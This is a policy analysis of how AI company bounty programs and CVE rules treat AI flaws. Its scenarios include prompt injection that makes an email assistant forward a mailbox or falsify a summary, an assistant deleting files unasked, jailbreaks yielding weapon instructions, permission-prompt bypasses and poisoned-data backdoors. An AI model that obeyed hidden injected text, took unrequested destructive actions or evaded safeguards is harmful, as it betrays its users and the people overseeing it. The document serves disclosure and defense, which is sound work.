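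Some difference may be justified, because a conventional flaw might expose every user's messages at once, while an injection usually has to reach each victim's agent separately and may fail. But OpenAI could account for this by giving less dangerous flaws a lower severity rating, rather than setting a lower maximum for every injection.

### What Anthropic's security bounty covers

Anthropic (2026) closed its vulnerability disclosure program on May 7, 2026 and told researchers to use its bug bounty instead. The old program had excluded "content issues with model prompts and responses" and adversarial testing of models. Reports of jailbreaks and other safety concerns went to a dedicated email address.

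The bounty policy that Anthropic published the same day keeps this division. It covers vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code but excludes issues related to model content and responses, such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Researchers can still email Anthropic about these issues, but the policy promises no reward. Its safe harbor covers people who research and disclose vulnerabilities under the policy. Unlike the safe harbor in OpenAI's older policy, it does not expressly cover research on model issues.

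The May 7 policy does not mention prompt injection. Its examples of excluded model issues all concern what a model says, so a researcher could argue that an injection that steals data belongs in the security bounty. Anthropic could answer that when a model follows hidden text, the fault is in its responses and not in the surrounding code. Anthropic can change the policy at any time, but it applies the version in force when a researcher discloses a flaw.

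Anthropic's approach to agents is clearest in Claude Code, its programming assistant, which can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Claude Code shows the user a permission prompt before it runs certain commands, and Anthropic treats ways around that prompt as vulnerabilities. This fits a policy about code, because engineers can check whether the prompt appeared when it should have, regardless of why the model attempted the command.

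A valid report of a bypass may still earn nothing. At the time of the May policy, Anthropic was working on a broader fix for these bypasses. It continued to accept reports but warned researchers that it would probably close as duplicates any that the fix would cover. This warning is more specific than Microsoft's exclusion for patterns under broad investigation, but researchers can't see the planned fix, so they can't tell in advance whether their bypass is new.

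When a user turns on auto-accept mode, however, Claude Code can edit every file in the current working folder without asking. Other software on the computer may later execute those files. Anthropic considers the user responsible if this happens and does not consider it a vulnerability in Claude Code.

The argument for this rule is that the user chose to give up a protection for convenience. If Anthropic treated every consequence of that choice as a bug, it would have to pay for reports of the mode working as designed. The argument against it is that a user may have agreed to let Claude edit files without understanding that another program could run them. The policy also makes no exception for edits that a stranger prompted through hidden text, which a user who trusts Claude's judgment hasn't necessarily agreed to.

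If a researcher shows that users misunderstand such a security risk, Anthropic may describe it in its documentation and can pay $100 for the report. This is more than the researcher would get for a report closed as Informative, and Anthropic publicly acknowledges the risk. But the product still behaves as before, so users have to read the warning and protect themselves.

### Reports A to D in the two systems

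The following table applies the rules to the email assistant, first as an OpenAI product and then as an Anthropic one.

| Report | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A: a stranger's hidden text makes the assistant forward the mailbox | Safety bounty, up to $7,500 at the launch rates, if it works at least half the time | Security bounty if a fault in the code allowed it; otherwise unclear |
| B: a stranger's hidden text makes the assistant give a false summary | Probably excluded, unless OpenAI makes an exception | Probably a model response, reported by email with no promised reward |
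| C: the user obtains forbidden instructions | Excluded from both public bounties | Excluded from the security bounty and reported by email |
| D: the assistant deletes files unasked | Possibly a harmful action, but probably excluded because there is no attacker | No clear category unless the assistant bypassed a permission prompt |

OpenAI's safety rules describe report A almost exactly. OpenAI's maximum reward is half of what Google offers for exfiltration through a flagship product, before Google's bonuses. At Anthropic, the researcher would do better to look for a failed control than to emphasize that the model followed a stranger's instructions. If the assistant was supposed to ask before sending mail and didn't, the flaw would resemble a permission bypass in Claude Code. If it was allowed to send mail without asking, the researcher would have to persuade Anthropic that the theft was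 more than a bad model response.

Report B probably falls outside OpenAI's safety program. It involves a kind of attacker the program covers, but the assistant neither leaked information nor acted on the user's account. OpenAI could make an exception if the false summary led directly to serious harm, such as a payment to a criminal, and if engineers could address the problem with a discrete change. The researcher would also have to show that the hidden text caused the error. Anthropic could more easily call the report a content issue, since only the text of the response was wrong.

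Report C is the easiest to sort because neither company's public security or safety bounty covers it. The reporter can still send it to OpenAI through its feedback form or to Anthropic by email. A private program would pay for the jailbreak only if it met that program's narrower target.

OpenAI's announcement seems to allow report D, since its broad provision covers harmful actions by an agent and does not mention an attacker. But ITPro reports that the program's general rules require a flaw that an attacker can abuse. The user who lost the files would have to show how someone else could consistently cause the deletion. At Anthropic, D would be a code issue if the assistant had skipped a required permission prompt. If the user had already authorized the assistant to delete files, Anthropic might regard the deletion as a model error or as a consequence of the user's choice.

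### Does a second channel close the gap?

Report A is the strongest case for OpenAI's approach. The researcher no longer has to show a separate security impact, because the safety program has a category for hijacking an agent to steal data. The program also accepts problems that fit poorly in a security bounty, such as an agent that abuses OpenAI's website at scale.

One argument against separating safety reports from security reports is that researchers then face two boundaries. OpenAI must first decide whether the report describes an eligible flaw or an excluded content issue, and then whether the safety or the security team owns it. A researcher may agree that the flaw is real and severe but still dispute the choice of team because of the reward. The distinction also matters little to victims, who lose the same private messages whichever team handles the report.

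Anthropic avoids that dispute over reward tables by having a single public bounty for security flaws, but the distinction between code and model flaws matters more. A hijacked agent usually involves both, since the model follows the attacker's text and the code lets it act. If Anthropic attributes the flaw to the model, a researcher who has found a way to steal a user's data can only report it to the email address used for jailbreaks.

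OpenAI's safety program therefore closes a gap, at least for hijacked agents that misbehave reliably. Its second boundary is a problem mainly because the two programs pay such different amounts. OpenAI could keep its specialist teams but, like Google, pay the higher reward when both programs could apply. Researchers would then have much less reason to dispute which team received their report.

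## Why are most jailbreaks excluded, and which ones earn a reward?

Report C, in which a user gets forbidden instructions from the email assistant, earns nothing from the public bounties of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic. Looking back on the first year of its AI rewards, Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. First, a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Second, duplicate jailbreaks are hard to identify, which matters because Google rewards only the first person to report a flaw. Third, a model may have infinitely many possible jailbreaks, so preventing them all may be infeasible.

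Google acknowledged that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" and that researchers kept asking it to include them. It also planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact and recognize duplicates. Google therefore regarded its first two reasons as practical problems that research might solve.

### Harm outside the conversation

The first reason applies well to most jailbreaks. If a user tricks a chatbot into swearing, only that user sees the result, and they wanted it. OpenAI lists rude language and information that anyone could easily find with a search engine as examples of what its Safety Bug Bounty won't reward.

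This reason fails when the user wants to hurt someone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. The victims of such an attack may never have used the model. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The testers did this in their own session, but a terrorist who did the same could harm people outside it.

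Google is right that a jailbreak's impact is hard to assess. A report of stolen emails can include proof of the theft, but the only evidence in a jailbreak report is the model's answer. The triage team has to judge whether that answer is accurate and whether it would let someone do harm that they couldn't do already. If the answer describes how to make a biological weapon, this takes a specialist, who can't test the instructions by following them.

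Anthropic has proposed a way to make this judgment for cyberattacks. It released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the US government shut down access within days because of an alleged jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* argues that a shared standard of severity would help developers triage new jailbreaks and explain the risk to governments. Anthropic began work on one with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

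The draft that Anthropic published in July 2026 scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Google made the same comparison in 2023 when it excluded harmful uses that other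 tools already allowed, and Microsoft makes it when it asks whether harmful content is available elsewhere.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped found, has also drafted a scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the scale scores similar factors from zero to three and gives the most weight to what an attacker gains. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then. Both drafts concern cyberattacks, and their usefulness will depend on whether companies give the same jailbreak the same score. But they weaken Google's first reason, because graders can use them without identifying a victim.

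### Duplicates and an unlimited supply

Google's second reason is stronger. Engineers can often trace two reports of an ordinary bug to the same piece of code. Duplicate jailbreaks are harder to identify, because two that look different may succeed for the same reason, and two that look alike may exploit different weaknesses. HackerOne treats reports as duplicates if one fix resolves them all, but that test helps only once the engineers know what the fix is.

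Barton-Cooper and Gleave favor more reporting, but research by one of them provides some evidence of the problem. It found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. A program could count these as hundreds of flaws or as new combinations of a few known techniques. At $25,000 each, 100 combinations would cost the program $2.5 million, and it might not learn of a single new technique.

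There is also good evidence for the third reason, at least for current models. In 2024, Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, said in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* that people broadly recognized all deployed models as "jailbreakable to some extent". UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that AISI could still bypass the safeguards of every system it tested, although the safeguards had improved and some companies' were better than others'.

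Even if the supply of jailbreaks is unlimited, the next one can be hard to find. AISI's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Indian Express. That would stop most casual users, though not a determined group. The testers pass their findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems. If each fix makes the next jailbreak take longer to find, reports are useful even if some jailbreaks are never reported. Software companies pay for conventional bugs on the same basis, without expecting to find them all.

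A report is more useful when a company can fix more with it. Google has said that these problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If they are right, one report can protect against many attacks, though a model may have many other classes of jailbreak. The third reason is therefore a good argument against an open offer to pay for every jailbreak, but only a weak argument against paying for a few carefully chosen ones.

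### Anthropic's universal jailbreak bounties

Anthropic and OpenAI do pay for a chosen few. Both look for universal jailbreaks, and both concentrate on weapons that could kill many people.

In August 2024, Anthropic announced a new round of its invitation-only bug bounty program, which had covered safety problems in its released models. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited applications from experienced AI security researchers and people who had shown they could find jailbreaks. Those selected would test an unreleased safety system. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk domain, such as cybersecurity or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. To count as universal, the jailbreak had to get the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. According to Axios, a flaw that made a model reveal credit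 card information once, but that nobody could reproduce, would not have qualified.

The next round, in May 2025, raised the maximum reward to $25,000. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) asked researchers to attack an unreleased version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against jailbreaks by following a list of principles about what content to allow. The classifiers protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and only jailbreaks relevant to CBRN weapons counted. The round ended on May 18, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new program that tested the classifiers on Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media and other public sites.

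In March 2026, Anthropic described an ongoing program that pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Researchers can apply at any time. Accepted researchers get a set of harmful biological questions and free access to the model and classifiers that protect Anthropic's most advanced release. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy using an internal rubric, and pays on a sliding scale. It also uses the program to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks.

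These reports are easier to handle than report C because Anthropic chose a classifier as the target. A classifier has a defined function, like the permission prompt in Claude Code, so graders can check whether it blocked an answer it should have blocked. Engineers can then change the classifier and rerun the same jailbreak.

### OpenAI's biological-risk campaigns

OpenAI (2025) set a stricter test for its first campaign, in July 2025. It asked researchers to find a single prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer all ten of the company's biological and chemical safety questions. The prompt had to work in a new chat. OpenAI invited researchers it already trusted and reviewed applications from others.

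OpenAI repeated the challenge for its next model, and its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Under OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), the prompt could not trigger moderation, so a researcher had to get past that safeguard as well as the model's refusals. In both campaigns, the first universal jailbreak would earn $25,000, and the first team to answer all ten questions with several prompts would earn $10,000. The larger reward for a universal jailbreak makes sense because an attacker can share a single prompt as a ready-made tool, whereas a collection of prompts may need more work for each new question.

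OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the challenge to five biological questions and covered the model only in the Codex desktop application. It dropped the fixed prize for using several prompts, though OpenAI could still pay smaller amounts for partial success. In July 2026, OpenAI turned it into a continuing private program, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000 for both models. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27. Applicants to the continuing program give their name, affiliation and experience, and must already have a ChatGPT account.

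| Program | Target | Test | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Unreleased safety system | A set number of harmful questions | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Consistent success across many CBRN topics | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, as of March 2026 | Classifiers on its most advanced model | Detailed answers to a set of biological questions | $35,000 |
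| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | One prompt, ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | GPT-5 | The same, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, April to July 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | One prompt, five biological questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| OpenAI, from July 2026 | GPT-5.6, with later changes possible | A universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

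The rising rewards don't show whether the safeguards have improved. A company might offer more because researchers are finding it harder to succeed, because too few are applying, or because a success would now be more dangerous. Outsiders would need to know how many people took part, how long they spent and how many succeeded to tell which explanation is right. Anthropic called its earlier bounties successful in its March 2026 description but didn't give these figures, and OpenAI's July 2026 announcement also omits them for its earlier campaigns.

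### How a fixed test makes jailbreaks easier to judge

A fixed set of questions lets graders decide in advance what a harmful answer would contain. They don't have to assess the danger of each researcher's chosen subject, and they can compare submissions directly. OpenAI also requires a clean chat, which makes results easier to reproduce because every attempt starts from the same point.

Asking several questions also makes a prompt less likely to pass by luck. If a prompt gets a harmful answer to each question half the time, and the results are independent, it would succeed on all ten questions in about one of every 1,000 runs. A prompt that worked 90% of the time on each question would succeed on all ten in about 35% of runs. The jailbreak test therefore requires much greater reliability than OpenAI's injection rule, which requires a 50% success rate for one behavior.

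Cutting the test from ten questions to five made it easier, if nothing else changed. The prompt with a 50% per-question success rate would pass about once in 32 runs, and the one with a 90% rate would pass in 59% of them. But the new questions may have been harder, or the safeguards stronger.

The universality requirement also leaves fewer eligible jailbreaks, because it excludes those that work on only one question. In its campaigns for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI avoided most of the remaining problem with duplicates by reserving the full reward for the first universal jailbreak. It didn't have to decide whether a second one was really different from the first, and it knew in advance how much it might owe for the main prize.

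Anthropic has less protection against duplicates because it pays for each "novel" universal jailbreak, and its program description doesn't define "novel." It could change the classifiers after the first report and check whether the second jailbreak still works. This is HackerOne's single-fix test, but it is easier to apply to a classifier that engineers can update separately from the model.

These rules can exclude dangerous jailbreaks. Someone who already knows most of the steps in making a weapon may need the answer to only one question. A jailbreak that answered only that question would fail OpenAI's test, although OpenAI might make a partial award. One argument for favoring breadth anyway, given in Anthropic's cyber scale, is that a broad jailbreak is more likely to help with every step of an attack. But the scale also lets graders raise the severity rating of a narrow or unreliable jailbreak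 if its output is dangerous enough.

Suppose the forbidden instructions in report C were for a biological weapon. To earn a reward, the researcher would still have to be admitted to a private program, show that the same method worked on the other questions, and attack the right product. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 campaign would not have covered an email assistant, even one that used the same model. If the instructions were for committing fraud, neither company's biological program would pay for the jailbreak, however reliably it worked.

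### What the UK agencies recommend

Private bounties are one form of what the UK's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) call safeguard bypass programs. Their joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, explores how far cybersecurity methods can reduce risks from generative AI. The agencies distinguish bounty programs from disclosure programs, as conventional security does.

The first condition in Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* is that a developer should already manage security and disclosure well, because otherwise it might mishandle the bypasses that people report. The advice draws on the NCSC's research and on AISI's experience of evaluating safeguards and judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

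Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* gives three further conditions. The developer should define the scope clearly so participants know what counts as success. It should review its safeguards and deal with any weaknesses before opening the program, which also saves it from paying outsiders to find what its own staff could have found. And it should make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique identifier and providing tools to copy and share it.

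The biological bounties have a clear scope because a fixed set of questions defines exactly what participants should aim for. The clean chat makes results easier to reproduce. Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the companies dealt with known weaknesses first. The agencies also warned that triage could take a lot of work and that a program does not by itself make a model safer.

They left several questions open, including how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where a model will be used, how public the programs should be, and how organizations could work together on attacks that succeed against several companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic require participants to sign a nondisclosure agreement, which makes such cooperation harder.

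Anthropic says its agreement lets participants reveal that the program exists and that they took part. They need permission to disclose the questions, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, model responses, findings and communications, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. They argue that neither agreement clearly allows a researcher to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

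Secrecy makes sense before a fix, because anyone who read about a working jailbreak could use it. The case for secrecy is weaker afterward. An old jailbreak may still work on other companies' models, but that is also a reason to let researchers warn those companies privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful responses confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected companies.

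Anthropic already allows most of this for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing a nondisclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Unlike the biological program, the cyber program doesn't pay.

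## What makes an AI flaw eligible for a CVE identifier?

Companies exclude most jailbreaks from their bounties partly to limit payouts. A CVE identifier comes with no payment, so the CVE Program only has to consider whether a product contains a vulnerability that people need a common name for. The CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) that assign the identifiers must follow the program's rules. The current version, 4.2.0, in force since August 2026, mentions AI only once, in a provision that bars CNAs from basing a decision solely on the type of technology. CNAs therefore have to assess reports of misbehaving models under rules written for all kinds of products.

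The CVE Program uses "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for decisions it leaves to the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). Most of the rules on whether a vulnerability exists are recommendations, so two CNAs could follow them carefully and still disagree about the same AI flaw.

### The definition of a vulnerability

The CVE program's definition of a vulnerability has two parts. The first is that someone can exploit one or more weaknesses in a product, with a negative effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. That means private information gets out, someone alters information they shouldn't, or people can't use a system when they need it. In Report A, a stranger's email makes the assistant forward a mailbox, which is a clear loss of confidentiality.

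The second part of the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability covers "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows the violation of a security policy, even an unwritten one. This suits AI systems because a flaw can qualify without anyone finding a faulty line of code. For example, users of an AI email assistant would expect it not to take orders from strangers, and a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) could treat that expectation as an implicit policy even if the company never wrote it down.

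A semicolon separates the two parts, and the rules don't specify whether either part alone is enough or whether the second only restates the first. This hardly matters for most software, because an attacker who violates a security policy has usually exploited a weakness, but it matters for report D, in which the assistant deleted files and nobody exploited anything.

Under rule 4.1.2, CNAs should not count conditions or behaviors as vulnerabilities if they have no security impact. Its examples of security impact are an attacker gaining access, a target becoming less available, and any other violation of security policy. Like Google's and Microsoft's criteria, the rule is based on impact, but it is much less detailed and sets no minimum success rate. A CNA needs reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists, so a prompt injection that steals the contents of a mailbox on 20% of attempts could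 receive an identifier, even though it would probably fail OpenAI's 50% threshold for a safety bounty.

Rule 4.2.3 of the CVE Program's CNA rules forbids CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to decide whether to assign an identifier solely by the type of technology, and lists AI and machine learning among its examples. The program introduced this rule in 2024 with version 4.0 and explained that no technology was automatically excluded. A CNA can still refuse a report about an AI system for another reason, such as the lack of a security impact.

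Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that still can't decide whether an issue is a vulnerability after a reasonable effort should assign an identifier, so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. This favors the researcher, unlike in bounty programs, where doubt usually works against them. But the rule applies only if the CNA admits it is unsure, so a vendor that is sure its product has no vulnerability can ignore it.

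### Bypassing a safeguard

Rule 4.1.6 matters most for jailbreaks such as report C. It recommends that CNAs not count the ability to bypass an inherently imperfect technique for detecting or mitigating attacks as a vulnerability. Nobody expects a malware scanner to catch every new virus, for example, so a missed virus isn't evidence of a vulnerability in the scanner. The rule allows exceptions, such as when the technique is fundamentally ineffective or a product's implementation of it has a specific vulnerability.

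The rule doesn't mention language models, so applying it to their safeguards is an inference. The inference is strong for classifiers, which are designed to detect forbidden requests and answers but sometimes miss them. It is weaker for models trained to refuse, because the refusal comes from the model itself rather than a separate detector. Jailbreaks show that this training is imperfect too.

On this reading, an ordinary jailbreak doesn't qualify for a CVE identifier. A coding error that made a classifier skip some messages could qualify, because the vulnerability would be in the implementation. A researcher with a universal jailbreak might instead argue that the safeguard was fundamentally ineffective. The rules don't define a threshold for ineffectiveness, but a safeguard that takes experts hours to defeat probably isn't fundamentally ineffective.

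The previous rules, which the CVE Program adopted in May 2025, contained a different exception. A bypass could count as a vulnerability if the product explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed to do so. For example, if a company advertised that its assistant blocked every request for biological weapons instructions, a single jailbreak that disproved the claim could have counted. Version 4.2.0 no longer lists this exception, a change its revision history describes as a clarification. CNAs could still treat such a failure as a vulnerability, because the exceptions in both versions are only examples, but researchers can no longer cite one that fits.

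A vendor shouldn't be able to use rule 4.1.6 to dismiss report A. Suppose the company had a filter for hidden instructions and the stranger's email got past it. The bypass alone might not count, but the assistant would already send the mailbox to a stranger before the company added the filter, and that weakness remains.

Keller, in *No CVE, no problem?*, attributes a similar distinction to the CVE Program's AI Working Group without giving a source. He says the group's early conclusions were that an injection that only evades detection would generally not get an identifier, but one that produces a classic security weakness, such as exposing personal data, could.

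### Does the identifier belong to the model or the application?

A CNA that accepts report A still has to decide which product to name in the record. The email application forwarded the mailbox, but the model's response to a stranger's text caused it to do so. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that the identifier should nearly always go to the application or the framework (the software that loads and runs the model). NVIDIA describes a model as a mathematical system stored in a file. The exploitable weaknesses are in the code around it, which handles users' sessions and data and controls who can query the model.

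NVIDIA compares this to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts information from a database one bit at a time through an application that doesn't clean up the queries it passes on. The database works as designed, so the vulnerability is in the application.

NVIDIA would apply two tests before giving a model an identifier. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and the problem must be specific enough to that model for an identifier to help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks almost no attack passes either test:

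- If someone copies a model by querying it, the service failed to control access or revealed too much in its outputs.
- If someone recovers training data, the remedy is to monitor queries or add privacy protections to the system as a whole.
- If someone jailbreaks a model, the model applied what it had learned, and the application failed to detect or limit the attack.
- If malicious code runs when a program loads a model file, the file format or the framework is at fault, and a safer format removes the risk.

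Every model with unrestricted access is open to attacks such as copying and jailbreaking. NVIDIA therefore thinks that a CVE identifier for one model would only record a weakness they all share, and would add noise to a catalog that security teams use to decide what to patch.

NVIDIA makes one exception, for models trained on poisoned data. An attacker who slips malicious examples into the training data can give a model a backdoor, for example one that makes it mislabel images. An identifier might help here because the poisoned weights are a particular file that users can identify and stop using. Even then, NVIDIA often prefers to check where data and model files came from. The CVE rules allow the exception, since CNAs may count a product that someone has modified to become malicious as a vulnerability.

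NVIDIA's argument is weakest in its comparison with SQL injection. A programmer can use a database safely because databases let an application send commands and data separately. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate their owner's instructions from the text of a stranger's email. The application's developer can limit the damage but can't remove this weakness. A CVE record that names only the application leaves out the model, whose developer has the best chance of reducing the weakness.

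CVE Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality or follow its specification. If there is a secure way to use that functionality or specification, each product known to be vulnerable must get its own identifier. Otherwise, a single identifier must cover the problem. If the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) isn't sure, it should assign separate identifiers.

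Suppose 100 companies build email assistants on the same model, and all of them are vulnerable to the attack in report A. If asking the user before sending mail is secure, each company could receive its own identifier for omitting that step, and the model would receive none. NVIDIA wants this outcome. Report B is different because an assistant can't summarize a stranger's email without letting the model read it. If no known design stops hidden text from corrupting the summary, the same rule suggests one identifier for the shared problem, which would in effect belong to the model.

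This too is an inference, because the rule wasn't written with models in mind. A neighboring rule makes it less certain, because products that are vulnerable through shared code must share one identifier, and the rules don't specify whether a model's weights count as code. The program's board had already discussed the need for more guidance on flaws in specifications, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024).

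NVIDIA also relies on only part of the CVE definition. It describes a vulnerability as a weakness that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and leaves out the conditions and behaviors that allow a policy violation. The CVE rules also don't exempt a product because it works as designed. Under them, for example, a cryptographic algorithm can become a vulnerability as computers get faster, and the catalog contains such cases. Such an algorithm is also mathematics that works as specified, and its weakness affects every product that uses it.

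But no language model is immune to injection, so users can't switch to a safe one the way they can replace an outdated algorithm with a stronger one. It is therefore still worth asking, as NVIDIA does, whether an identifier would help users. It could help if one version of a model were much easier to hijack than the next, because everyone using the old version would know to upgrade.

Keller argues for AI flaw identifiers on more practical grounds. Without them, findings are scattered across blogs and company advisories under different names, and security teams can't easily remove duplicates or set priorities. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* points out that a US government plan also encourages organizations to share known AI vulnerabilities through existing channels. These are good arguments for a shared list of AI flaws, but they don't show that the list has to be the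 CVE catalog.

### When the vendor denies that a flaw exists

A vendor that is a CNA usually has the first opportunity to assign an identifier, known in rule 4.2.1 as the right of first refusal. Companies that aren't CNAs don't have this right, and the CVE Program warned when it announced version 4.0 of the rules that it would not contact them to offer it. An AI company outside the program may have less say in whether a flaw in its product gets an identifier than one that has joined.

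If a flaw is already public, the vendor loses control of the decision whether to assign an identifier when it has announced in advance that it won't assign one, or when it refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours. The decision then passes to a Root, an organization that oversees a group of CNAs. The Root must determine for itself whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, the Root must direct another CNA to assign an identifier as quickly as possible, and no later than 72 hours after the Root learned of the refusal.

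GitLab's policy of not issuing identifiers for beta features looks like an advance refusal of this kind. If the email assistant were a beta product under such a policy and report A became public, a Root would have to consider the report even though the vendor's policy already ruled out an identifier.

The vendor's reason for refusing to assign an identifier matters more if the flaw is not yet public. If the vendor agrees that a vulnerability exists but chooses not to assign an identifier, the requester can ask a CNA of last resort, which handles cases that other CNAs don't, or assign one directly if they represent a CNA with appropriate scope. Version 4.2.0 clarified that this doesn't require a formal dispute. If the vendor denies that there is a vulnerability, the requester must go through the program's dispute process.

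A vendor that wants to keep a flaw out of the catalog is therefore better off denying that it is a vulnerability than admitting it and declining to assign an identifier. Denial is easier with AI flaws than with most others, because the vendor can describe the behavior as a known limitation of language models. The rules do favor acceptance in one respect, since CNAs should agree when a vendor determines that its product has a vulnerability, but there is no matching rule for when the vendor determines that it doesn't.

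The parties should first try to settle a dispute themselves. If they can't, it may go to MITRE, the US nonprofit that acts as the program's secretariat, oversees many of its CNAs and runs a CNA of last resort. If a dispute over a refusal to assign an identifier is valid, MITRE can assign one within another CNA's scope, provided it oversees that CNA.

A vendor's decision that an issue is not a vulnerability isn't final. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) describe a recent case in which another CNA disputed such a decision on the researcher's behalf. MITRE put the two organizations in contact, and the CNA that had brought the dispute eventually published the record. The minutes don't identify the product, so the case may not have involved AI.

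At the same meeting, in January 2026, the board was told that the 72-hour period should begin only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, not when the report arrives. This is hard to reconcile with the rule for public flaws, under which the Root makes its determination *after* the vendor has refused or stayed silent. The revision history lists no change to that rule in August. If this reading is correct, a vendor could spend weeks considering whether a manipulated model counts as vulnerable before the period began. AI flaws are especially prone to this delay because determining whether a vulnerability exists is the hardest part.

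Assigning an identifier is also difficult when the model and the application come from different companies and each says the flaw belongs to the other. CNAs already have such disputes over ordinary software. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe an experimental process called "Dibs", which coordinates assignments when a high-profile public vulnerability has no identifier because several CNAs each say another is responsible. Dibs could help with a well-known flaw in an AI product, but not with one that is still private.

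Researchers may also have promised a bounty program that they won't publish without permission. Since August 2026, CNAs have had to offer a way to request an identifier without accepting terms that restrict the work needed to assign it and publish the record. A CNA that doesn't offer one loses its right of first refusal. If the email company accepted requests only through a bounty platform that let it block publication, the researcher in report A could take the request to another CNA. The rule doesn't release researchers from confidentiality agreements they have already signed, so it helps most if they read the terms before submitting.

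MITRE finds that disputes over CVE records are more common after publication than before. A CNA that marks a record as disputed must add an explanation, and the record can stay in the catalog. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record an October discussion of what to do with permanently disputed records. Some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to settle them, while others preferred to show both positions and let users decide. Under the second approach, a company that considered report A a mere model limitation could have its objection shown beside the identifier.

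### The AI Working Group's draft playbook

The CVE Program has been trying since 2024 to give CNAs more specific guidance on AI. Its AI Working Group asked members whether particular cases deserved an identifier, and the answers were "surprisingly mixed", according to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025). These members had volunteered to work on the subject, so CNAs with less interest in AI are unlikely to agree more often.

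The group then began writing a playbook for triaging AI flaws and assigning identifiers to them. In April 2025, the CVE Program (2025) reported that the group planned to review a first draft in May, along with a proposal to add AI tags to CVE records. By mid-year, the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) listed July 7 as the expected date for the first draft.

On October 1, 2025, the board discussed a draft playbook for organizations releasing products with AI features. It covered prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. The group emphasized that most problems arise in applications rather than models, which is close to NVIDIA's position but allows for exceptions. Board members wanted precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit. They also supported publishing case studies on the CVE website but hadn't decided whether to publish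 the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

Searches in October 2026 turned up no final version. The program's more recent public work on AI has focused mainly on using AI to find vulnerabilities in other software. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on that subject in July, for which more than 700 people registered. It has also started a pilot that lets AI companies assign identifiers for bugs their models discover (the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*). Neither the forum nor the pilot addresses when a model's own misbehavior is a vulnerability.

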